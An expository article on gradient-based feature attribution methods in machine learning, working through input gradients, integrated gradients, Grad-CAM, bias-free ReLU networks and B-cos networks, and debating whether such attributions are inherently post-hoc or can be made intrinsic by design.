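# Are gradient-based feature attributions necessarily post-hoc, and what would an intrinsic one be?

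## What a gradient-based attribution is

A gradient-based feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model using the derivatives of that output with respect to the model's inputs. It gives each input feature (a pixel of a photograph, a word of a review, a column of a table) a number that estimates how much the feature affected the output. For images, researchers usually display these numbers as a heatmap over the picture. Surveys such as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classify these methods as "post-hoc", meaning that people apply them to a finished model. Other researchers have designed or trained models so that the gradient itself describes how the model produced the output, and they dispute the label.

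### The input gradient

A model here is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a single number f(x), such as a house price or a classifier's score for the class "gazelle". The function is differentiable if a tiny change in any input changes the output at a definite rate. Neural networks are differentiable almost everywhere. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLU has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative, but its input is almost never exactly zero.

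The input gradient is the list of those rates of change, the partial derivatives:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ)

In a linear regression f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, the partial derivative with respect to xₖ is the coefficient βₖ, which statisticians use to judge a variable's effect. A neural network has no such coefficients, because its parameters far outnumber its features and do not match them one to one. Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, proposed using the partial derivatives instead, since there is still exactly one per feature. In a nonlinear model these derivatives change from one input to the next, though sometimes only slightly. Hechtlinger trained a small network to sort film reviews into positive and negative, averaged its gradients over the test set, and used the averages as the coefficients of a linear classifier. That classifier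 agreed with the network on 99.6 per cent of 25,000 reviews, so this network was close to linear.

The input gradient is different from the gradient used to train a neural network by gradient descent. Training uses the derivative of an error measure with respect to the model's weights, with the data held fixed, whereas the input gradient holds the weights fixed and varies the data. People confuse the two because one algorithm, back-propagation, computes both by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, make the same distinction when they optimise an image to raise a class score. The procedure resembles training, except that it changes the image and keeps the trained weights fixed.

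An explanation is not gradient-based just because the model it explains learned by gradient descent. Nearly every neural network learns this way, but people explain some of them without using gradients, for instance by covering patches of an image and measuring how much the score drops. Models trained in other ways can also have gradient-based explanations. Hechtlinger notes that one can estimate an input gradient for almost any kind of model by nudging one feature, running the model again and dividing the change in output by the size of the nudge.

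### Sensitivity and contribution

Simonyan and colleagues used the plain gradient itself as an explanation. They replace the classifier's score near a given image with its best linear approximation, whose coefficients are the entries of the input gradient. They then rank the pixels by the size of those entries, so the top pixels are the ones where a small change moves the score most.

The gradient measures sensitivity, but people who ask for an explanation often want to know how much each feature contributed to the model's score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. In the example, capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums invested. The gradient is (1.05, 10) whatever the sums are, and it is the right guide to where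 the next dollar should go. If the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the first supplies 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second supplies 10,000. So even in this linear model, the investment with the smaller gradient contributes more to the total.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a car detector. Sensitivity analysis addresses what makes an image "more/less a car", when the more basic question is what makes it a car. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, points out that the two quantities also have different units. A sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is in units of output. Its example is the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂).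 At (0, 0) the partial derivatives are 1 and 0, so to first order only changes in X₁ affect the output. But the sine term is 0 there, and the cosine term contributes the whole output of 1.

In practice, people confuse how sensitive the output is to a feature with how much that feature contributed to it. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports a regression test in which three features had linear effects. The plain gradient assigned each of them a value close to one at point after point, regardless of how much the feature had added to the prediction. This is fine for finding out how to alter the output, which someone constructing an adversarial example (an input changed minimally to fool the model) needs to know, but it is a defect in an account of where the output came from.

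Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the same terms but warns that they are also used differently in the literature, so "sensitivity" and "contribution" are safer.

### Multiplying by the input, and choosing a baseline

The obvious way to get from a sensitivity to a contribution is the investor's arithmetic, in which one multiplies each rate by the amount. This is gradient times input:

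aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model without a constant term, gradient times input gives each feature's exact share of the output. Outside linear models it can go wrong in two ways. First, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observe in *SmoothGrad*, a feature with the value zero always gets an attribution of zero. If black is encoded as 0, the heatmap for a classifier that correctly spots a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. The second problem is saturation, where a feature has already had its effect and the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, even though x is the only feature and has raised the output from 0 to 1.

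As the black ball shows, multiplying by xᵢ compares each feature with zero, as if zero meant that the feature was absent. Sundararajan and colleagues make this comparison explicit by defining an attribution relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of information. They argue that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black image as the baseline for images, which does not solve the problem with the black ball, and a vector of zeros for text.

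Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each average by the distance that the feature travelled:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 evaluations for it. On the saturating function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

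This is an instance of completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the output, or to the difference f(x) − f(x′) when there is a baseline. Integrated gradients has this property for any reasonably well-behaved f. Along the straight line, the output depends only on α, and by the chain rule its slope is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating that slope from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in output.

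Gradient times input is not complete in general, but it is complete for some nonlinear functions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) are therefore too strict when they write, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that it is complete only when f is linear. Montavon and colleagues had already identified a wider class, which includes the piecewise linear functions for which f(tx) = t·f(x) whenever t ≥ 0, so that doubling every input doubles the output. Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 shows that the products xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ sum to f(x). An engineer can give a ReLU network this property by leaving out the biases, which are the constants that units ordinarily add to their weighted sums.

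SmoothGrad, another common method, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, because an image classifier's raw gradient can fluctuate sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), also common, differentiates the class score with respect to the network's last layer of detected image patterns rather than the pixels, then uses the result to weight those patterns and combine them into a coarse heatmap.

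### The product of two features

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3). The derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other, so the gradient is (3, 2). Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03.

Gradient times input gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the first feature and 3 × 2 = 6 for the second. The sum is 12, twice the output. Scaling both inputs by t multiplies this function by t², so the earlier derivation of completeness now gives a sum of 2·f(x).

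For integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (2α, 3α) and the gradient at each is (3α, 2α). The average gradient over α from 0 to 1 is (1.5, 1). Multiplying its components by the distances 2 and 3 gives attributions of (3, 3), which sum to 6, as completeness requires.

(6, 6) is wrong as a division of the output into shares, but it correctly gives the effect of removing either feature alone, since setting x₁ or x₂ to zero lowers the output by 6. Integrated gradients divides the joint effect evenly, so its result doesn't show this. One number per feature is too little to record an interaction, and Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the contribution methods they compare, including these two, can correctly give the effect of removing every possible subset of features unless the model behaves linearly.

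The attribution also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (2, 0), only x₂ changes along the path, so the attribution becomes (0, 6). This also sums to 6, as completeness requires, but completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided between the features. Sarpong and Commey work through the same function at (1, 1) and regard both answers as valid, each relative to its own baseline.

Once the baseline is fixed, further axioms can determine how to divide credit among the features, but only within a given class of methods. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that requiring symmetry singles out the straight line among possible paths. Later authors found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) recount this history in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and give four sets of axioms that do single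 out integrated gradients within a given class. Sundararajan and colleagues also compared their method with one outside the class they considered, taken from the economics of cost-sharing. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while the cost-sharing method gives each feature half. They call the preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

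### Faithfulness

The arithmetic above can be checked, but it is harder to judge whether an attribution is a good explanation, because nobody has a list of the true contributions to compare it with. The usual standard is faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is persuasive but false.

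Human approval is therefore not a test of faithfulness. If people already understood the model well enough to grade the explanation, they would not need one. A common substitute is to erase the features that an attribution ranks highest and see whether the decision changes. But this test also relies on an assumption, that features contribute independently of one another, which is false for the product function. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be perfectly faithful on every input, and they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and regions of input instead of looking for a single counterexample to discredit it.

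### What is in dispute

Roughly, a post-hoc explanation is added to a finished model, while an intrinsic one is part of the model's design. Gradient methods look clearly post-hoc. Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that a backward pass after training gives the gradient without changing the model, and Selvaraju and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for the same reason.

Linear regression complicates this picture. Most people would call it interpretable by design, yet running the same backward pass on a finished regression returns its coefficients, which are the model. If "post-hoc" means that someone computes the explanation after training, then this gradient is post-hoc, and so is every other. If it means that nobody built the model so that its gradient would show how the output arises, the answer varies from model to model, and whether a deep nonlinear network can be built that way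 is an engineering question. Calling such a network "inherently interpretable" would not be enough to justify trusting it. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that the label is a claim like any other, and that models described this way should face the same tests of faithfulness as the rest.

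## The view that gradient attribution is always post-hoc

Engineers usually design and train a neural network to predict well. Someone who later wants an explanation differentiates the finished network and draws a heatmap. Nobody chose the architecture or training objective with that heatmap in mind, so it is partly luck if the heatmap explains the prediction well. People who say gradient attribution is always post-hoc generalise from this case, and most of the field's standard definitions support them.

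### The standard definitions

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency from post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works: whether a person can follow the whole calculation, understand its parts one at a time, or know how the training algorithm will behave. Post-hoc explanation covers what else people can learn from a model, often without learning how it works. Lipton puts the weights of a linear model under transparency, because one can describe each weight as the strength of association between a feature and the outcome. He puts gradient-based saliency maps under post-hoc explanation. He warns that a saliency map holds only locally, since moving a single pixel may produce a very different map, whereas a linear model describes a global relationship.

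Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, divide interpretation methods by the stage at which they are applied. In model-based interpretability, the analyst restricts the model's form before training, for instance by allowing only a few non-zero coefficients, which may reduce its predictive accuracy. Post hoc methods analyse a trained model without changing its predictions. Because training has already fixed the model's predictive accuracy, Murdoch and colleagues judge these methods by their descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned, and their relevancy, which is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into their problem.

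Molnar writes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* that the choice of learning algorithm determines whether a model is interpretable by design. Ordinary least squares, for example, returns a linear function whatever the data. Post-hoc methods come after training, and Molnar lists saliency maps among those made for neural networks. Wang and colleagues call models such as decision trees, which people can understand without any additional tool, "ante-hoc".

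*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) compares intrinsic and post-hoc explanation in a table. An intrinsic explanation is part of the model's architecture. In the post-hoc approach, developers produce the model without regard for explanation and create the explanations after training. The paper's text gives the gradient with respect to the input as its example of a post-hoc method.

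### Time and independence

These definitions mix two criteria, which Madsen and colleagues state in consecutive sentences. The first is timing, meaning that a post-hoc explanation is computed after the model has finished training. The second is independence, meaning that a post-hoc method is developed without reference to the model's architecture or how it learned, apart from simple conditions such as differentiability. A heatmap for an ordinary image classifier meets both, so in the usual case there is no need to say which one makes it post-hoc.

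Independence is the criterion that makes the label "post-hoc" matter. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), standard training optimises for prediction and does nothing to tie the quantities in an explanation to the prediction. A gradient explanation of such a model can still succeed, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. Computing an explanation later doesn't make it less correct.

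*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also objects that even faithful post-hoc explanations can be arbitrary, because many models can perform about equally well and have different explanations. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. The objection is less useful for distinguishing post-hoc from intrinsic methods, since Molnar describes the same effect among models that are interpretable by design, where an analyst may be unsure which of several good models to interpret.

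### Rudin's argument against separate explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. By an explanation she means a second model that reproduces most of the opaque model's behaviour. If it were faithful to everything the original computes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the opaque model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and someone relying on it can't be sure whether it is right in a given case.

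An imitation of a model can also match its predictions while misrepresenting how it makes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both features are correlated with race in the data she has studied. An imitation that used race could therefore match the original's predictions fairly well, but it would wrongly suggest to a judge that the original relied on race.

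Back-propagation calculates an input gradient from the network's own weights, so the gradient is the true slope of the output at that input, not an imitation of the model. It can be exactly right without being equal to the model because it describes the function's slope at only one point. Rudin's dilemma therefore doesn't show that gradients are false. It does apply when someone uses the gradient as a stand-in for the model, as Simonyan and colleagues did when they replaced a classifier near an image with its best linear approximation. That approximation is a second model, and it is wrong wherever the network curves away from it. It would match the network everywhere only if the network were linear, in which case Rudin would say the network was already interpretable.

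Rudin's other complaint about saliency maps applies better to gradients. A map shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them, so even an accurate attribution can leave the decision unexplained. She reproduces two heatmaps for one photograph, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both came from an attention method, but she expects the same of saliency maps in general, because they tend to highlight edges whatever the class.

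### The softmax argument

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, have an argument that is specific to gradients. A classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Now choose any function g(x) of the input and add it to every logit. The factor exp(g) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels:

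exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g)·exp(fᵢ) / (exp(g)·Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)) = pᵢ

But the gradient of each logit changes:

∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

The old and new networks give the same probabilities for every input. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log pᵢ for the correct class i, so it is also the same for both networks, and minimizing it does not determine which one training produces. As long as the network is flexible enough to represent g, its logit gradients could be almost anything. For example, if g = −fᵢ, the logit of class i is zero everywhere and its heatmap is blank, but the predicted probabilities stay the same.

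For example, suppose a classifier has two features and two classes, with logits 3x₁ for class A and x₁ for class B, so x₂ has no effect. Adding g = 10x₂ to both logits gives 3x₁ + 10x₂ and x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient of A's logit changes from (3, 0) to (3, 10), so x₂ now looks more important than x₁, although changing x₂ still doesn't affect either class's probability.

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that much of the literature, including the original saliency maps, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, works with logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier whose gradient maps researchers altered without changing its predictions.

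### Gradients after the softmax

The argument has a limit, which the small example already shows. The difference between the two logits is 2x₁ both before and after the change, because g cancels in any difference. It also cancels in the gradient of the loss, as Srinivas and Fleuret prove. That gradient is

∇ℓᵢ = −∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

and adding g to every logit contributes −∇g from the first term and +∇g from the second, since the probabilities sum to one. Anyone who differentiates a probability, its logarithm or a difference between logits is therefore safe from this particular manipulation.

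Whether this counts against gradient attribution depends on whether the model's output is its probabilities or its logits. Wang and colleagues list implementation invariance, the requirement that two models computing the same function receive the same attributions, among the widely accepted axioms for attribution. Logit gradients violate this axiom if the function maps the image to the probabilities. If it maps the image to the logits, the two networks compute different functions and the axiom does not apply. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes the same choice of output and favours gradients taken after the softmax as the better measure of how an input affects a class. That seems right for a classifier that people use for its probabilities or its decisions.

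Srinivas and Fleuret have a weaker result about loss gradients. Two models with exactly the same loss at every input must have the same loss gradients, so their construction lets the losses differ slightly. It adds a wave ε·sin(mx), with small height ε and high frequency m. This changes the loss by at most ε, but can change its slope in each feature by as much as m times ε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, a slope can change by 10 while the loss changes by at most 0.001. This proves that two nearly identical classifiers can have very different gradients, but not that training produces such classifiers. Srinivas and Fleuret say that the size of the effect depends on how smooth the model is.

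They also note that when a classifier is very confident, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, and small random effects of training can outweigh any information in the gradient. Taking the gradient after the softmax removes the arbitrary g, but it gives a weak signal on the images that the network classifies most confidently.

### The score-matching experiment

If training constrains the logit gradient so little, it is odd that ordinary classifiers produce such orderly heatmaps. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that these gradients carry information about the data. Suitably scaled, exp(fᵢ(x)) can serve as a probability density, an estimate of how likely the image x is among images of class i. The logit gradient then points in the direction that makes the image more typical of class i. They hypothesize that gradients look sensible when this implicit density is close to the real distribution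 of images.

To test it, Srinivas and Fleuret trained an 18-layer network in four ways on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The first version had ordinary training. The second added a score-matching term, which pushes the logit gradients towards the gradient of the data's log-density, and the third added a term with the opposite effect. The fourth added a gradient penalty that kept the logit gradients small. To assess the implicit densities, they started from random images, altered them step by step to raise the logit of a chosen class, and had a separately trained classifier identify the results.

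| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The loss of accuracy under score matching is partly due to the settings. In a later search, one combination of settings reached 75.37 per cent accuracy and 85.64 per cent on the generated images.

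They then tested the explanations by replacing the pixels that each network's gradient ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measuring the accuracy that remained. Gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks were the best at identifying pixels that the network did not need, and those from the network trained the opposite way were the worst. Because the better networks might simply be less affected by altered images, Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test with all four sets of gradients applied to the ordinary network. Gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks explained the ordinary network better than its own gradients did.

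This last result counts against the view that a network's gradient is the best guide to that network. A map that works better on a different model may do so because it reflects where objects usually appear in photographs. The density hypothesis is less certain. The gradient penalty doesn't refer to the distribution of images, yet it did better than score matching on the generated images, and Srinivas and Fleuret don't explain why. Smoother gradients could account for some of the improvement without density alignment, which Srinivas and Fleuret themselves call a possible cause. They advise against using logit gradients for interpretation unless the network was trained in one of the two better ways.

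### The reply from regression coefficients

Linear regression is a counterexample to the claim that gradient attribution is always post hoc, because its gradient is its coefficients. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes linear models as inherently interpretable and gradient methods as post hoc, then introduces gradient methods by differentiating a linear model, which puts the same coefficients in both categories.

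The time criterion can't separate post-hoc explanations from intrinsic ones, because it makes every explanation of a learned model post-hoc. Even the questions in a decision tree aren't known until the algorithm has fitted them to the data.

The standard definitions don't clearly separate intrinsic from post-hoc explanations, even for simple models. Murdoch and colleagues treat reading the coefficients of a sparse linear model as model-based interpretation, but they classify confidence intervals and significance tests for regression coefficients as post-hoc. Molnar counts logistic regression as interpretable by design but its odds ratios as post-hoc. An odds ratio is e raised to the power of a coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.7 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2. This one extra calculation seems unlikely to change the kind of explanation, and Molnar grants that the lines are blurred.

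A defender of this view could answer that coefficients can be read directly, whereas a gradient requires a further procedure. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) similarly defines post hoc methods as separate procedures whose explanations are outputs of the method and not of the model. But differentiating a regression is also a separate procedure, and it returns the model's own coefficients. Whether there is a separate procedure therefore matters less than whether the model's design determines in advance what that procedure will return.

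Independence classifies this case correctly. An analyst who chooses least squares knows before seeing any data that the fitted model will have one constant slope per feature. People often choose linear models for that reason. Lipton mentions that FICO, the credit-scoring company, cites interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. An engineer who trains an ordinary image classifier makes no comparable choice about its gradient. So the coefficients are intrinsic, the classifier's heatmap is post-hoc, and the view holds for the networks that most people build.

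Coefficients that count as intrinsic aren't necessarily easy to interpret. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The softmax argument also applies to such models. In a logistic regression with several classes, adding the same linear function to every logit changes all the coefficients without changing the probabilities. A common remedy is to design the model with one class's coefficients fixed at zero, which removes the freedom that makes the gradient arbitrary. The other coefficients are then read as comparisons with that class.

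### What independence leaves open

Madsen and colleagues word the independence criterion in two ways. In their text, an explanation method is post-hoc if it was developed without reference to the model, while in their table it is post-hoc if the model was produced without regard for explanation. The input gradient of an ordinary classifier is post-hoc under both wordings. If someone builds or trains a network so that its input gradient will explain its output, the gradient is still post-hoc under the first wording, because differentiation is a general tool that wasn't invented for this network. It is not post-hoc under the second, because the network's makers had the explanation in mind.

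Anyone defending "always" has to rely on the wording about the method, but that wording is too broad. It would again make the gradient of a linear regression post-hoc, because differentiation is no more specific to linear regression than to the new network. Madsen and colleagues don't apply the criterion that strictly. They say that a post-hoc method need not be generally applicable, and they regard even an unchanged post-hoc method as no longer post-hoc once developers have optimised the model for it.

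*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that looks harder to pass. It calls a method intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the model's path of computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. Regression coefficients pass this test, but an ordinary classifier's heatmap fails because overwriting every number in it would not change the prediction. The result again depends on the model, however. If a network produces its output by multiplying the input by a set of weights, and the gradient recovers those weights, then the numbers in the explanation are on the path of computation.

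The softmax argument likewise assumes that the network can represent g and that g makes no difference to the training loss. An architecture that restricts the logits can rule out many choices of g. A loss that contains the logit gradient depends on g, because adding g to the logits turns a penalty on ‖∇fᵢ‖² into a penalty on ‖∇fᵢ + ∇g‖². Srinivas and Fleuret used a penalty of this kind in their experiment. Either measure makes the gradient less arbitrary but doesn't by itself make it a faithful explanation, since a network could satisfy a penalty on large gradients with small gradients that explain nothing.

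## The view that architecture can make the gradient the explanation

If a heatmap is post-hoc because nobody designed the network with it in mind, the obvious remedy is to fix the network's form before training so that a backward pass has to return numbers the network used to compute its output. Linear regression already has such a form. Researchers have kept it in the last layer of a deep network, then in every layer of a ReLU network, and finally in networks built from a new kind of unit meant to make the numbers readable as well as exact.

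### Class activation mapping

A convolutional image classifier turns a photograph into a stack of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2016), worked with classifiers that do very little after this point. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, and a linear layer multiplies each mean by a weight and adds up the results. If a map has Z positions, and Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k at position (i, j), the score of one class is

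S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Both steps are linear, so the two sums can change places:

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)

M is the class activation map, or CAM. The score is the average of M, so the map divides the whole score among the positions.

Grad-CAM computes the same map by differentiation. The formula for S multiplies Aₖ(i, j) by wₖ/Z, so the derivative of S with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is wₖ/Z at every position. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over the positions, which again gives wₖ/Z, and uses the average as the weight of map k. The factor 1/Z is the same for every map, so rescaling the heatmap for display removes it. The only other difference is that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero.

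Suppose two maps have four positions each. The first has the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and the second has 0, 0, 2, 2, so both have a mean of 1. If their weights for the class "gazelle" are 3 and −1, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. The class activation map is 12, 0, −2, −2, and its mean is also 2. A backward pass gives a derivative of 3/4 at every position of the first map and −1/4 at every position of the second.

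Anyone can therefore find the weight 3 by opening the parameter file, or by running a backward pass and multiplying by 4. *COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) lists Grad-CAM among the post hoc methods, which fits most uses of it. The label is hard to defend here, because the backward pass recovers one of the model's parameters, as it does in linear regression. The weights also pass Gao and colleagues' test, since overwriting wₖ changes the score.

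The softmax argument still applies to them, however. Adding 5 to the second map's weight for every class raises every logit by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change, but the map for "gazelle" becomes 12, 0, 8, 8. The architecture guarantees that the gradient equals the weight, but an ordinary softmax loss doesn't determine the weight.

CAM also explains the score in terms of feature maps, not pixels. Software stretches the coarse grid over the photograph, but one position in the last feature map usually depends on pixels well outside the patch it covers. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) point out in *B-cos Networks* that Grad-CAM explains only one of the 121 layers in DenseNet-121, a standard classifier.

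### ReLU networks without biases

To carry the explanation back to the pixels, every layer needs a similar property. Ordinary ReLU networks come close. Once we know which units are active for a given input, meaning that their ReLUs pass on a positive value, only weighted sums and biases remain, so the network computes

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

The entries of W(x) are called dynamic weights because they change with the input, and b(x) is the biases' total contribution. A tiny change in the input normally leaves the same units active, so W(x) is exactly the input gradient, and the gradient leaves out only b(x).

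*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) eliminates b(x) by removing the bias from every layer, and calls the resulting networks X-DNNs. Doubling the input of an X-DNN doubles its output, so gradient times input adds up to the output by the identity derived earlier, known as Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions.

X-DNNs also have the same gradient at every point along the line from zero to the input, because differentiating both sides of f(tx) = t·f(x) with respect to x gives t·∇f(tx) = t·∇f(x). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients averages the gradient along this line and multiplies the result by the input. Since the gradient is constant, this equals gradient times input and takes one backward pass instead of many.

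Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂)

at the input (3, 1). The first unit receives 3 − 1 = 2 and the second receives 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both units are active and the gradient is (2, −1). The contributions are 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × (−1) = −1, which add up to 5.

Now put a bias of −1 inside the first ReLU:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₂)

The output falls to 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Both units are still active, so the gradient and the contributions don't change. The contributions still add up to 5, which leaves a remainder of −2.

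The bias also makes the two attribution methods give different results. On the path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the first unit is now inactive until the halfway point. The average gradient is therefore (1, 0), and integrated gradients gives (3, 0), which adds up to the correct output of 3. Compared with gradient times input, integrated gradients attributes 3 less to x₁ and 1 more to x₂, which spreads the remainder of −2 over the features.

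FullGrad, which Srinivas and Fleuret introduced in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), keeps the remainder separate. Scaling the input and all the biases together scales the output of a ReLU network, so Euler's theorem applies to the longer list:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

In the example, the first unit's bias is −1 and the derivative of the output with respect to it is 2, so FullGrad assigns the bias 2 × (−1) = −2. The total is then 6 − 1 − 2 = 3. This is complete, but the −2 belongs to a hidden unit and not to either feature. In a convolutional network each unit has a position in the image, so FullGrad can draw the bias terms as extra maps and combine them with the input map. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, object that combining so many maps into one picture requires a choice of post-processing, which has its own trade-offs.

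Removing the biases avoids that choice but can make the network less accurate. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary classifiers without biases on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their accuracies were lower than those published for the usual versions by between 0.8 percentage points, for the 11-layer VGG-11, and 7.3 points, for the 101-layer ResNet-101.

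Completeness doesn't make the dynamic weights easy to interpret either. Arya and colleagues say that people often find W(x) hard to interpret even in networks without biases. This is partly because a linear classifier's weights depend on all the classes it has to separate. Böhle and colleagues illustrate this with two small classification problems that share one cluster of points and differ only in the position of the other. The best linear weights for the shared cluster differ considerably between the two problems, so they describe the cluster poorly.

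### Units that need aligned weights

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele first addressed readability in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021), which introduced CoDA networks. Each unit in a CoDA network computes a weight vector from its input, limits the vector's length, and multiplies the input by it. The unit can therefore produce a large output only if the vector points in nearly the same direction as the input, so the weights have to resemble the pattern the unit is responding to.

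Their B-cos networks achieve something similar with a simpler unit, which engineers can substitute for the weighted sums in existing architectures. An ordinary unit computes wᵀx, which equals ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(x, w), where the cosine is 1 if the weights and the input point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A B-cos unit rescales the weights to a vector ŵ of length 1 and multiplies the result by an extra power of the cosine:

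B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

If B = 1, the extra factor disappears and the unit is linear. Most of the experiments use B = 2.

For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction, so its cosine is 1 and its output is 5 for any B. A unit with weights (1, 0) is less well aligned, with a cosine of 0.6. Its output is 3 when B = 1, and falls to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 when B = 2 and 1.08 when B = 3.

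The extra factor is just a number, so it can be absorbed into the weights. The dynamic weights of a unit are

w(x) = |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) · ŵ

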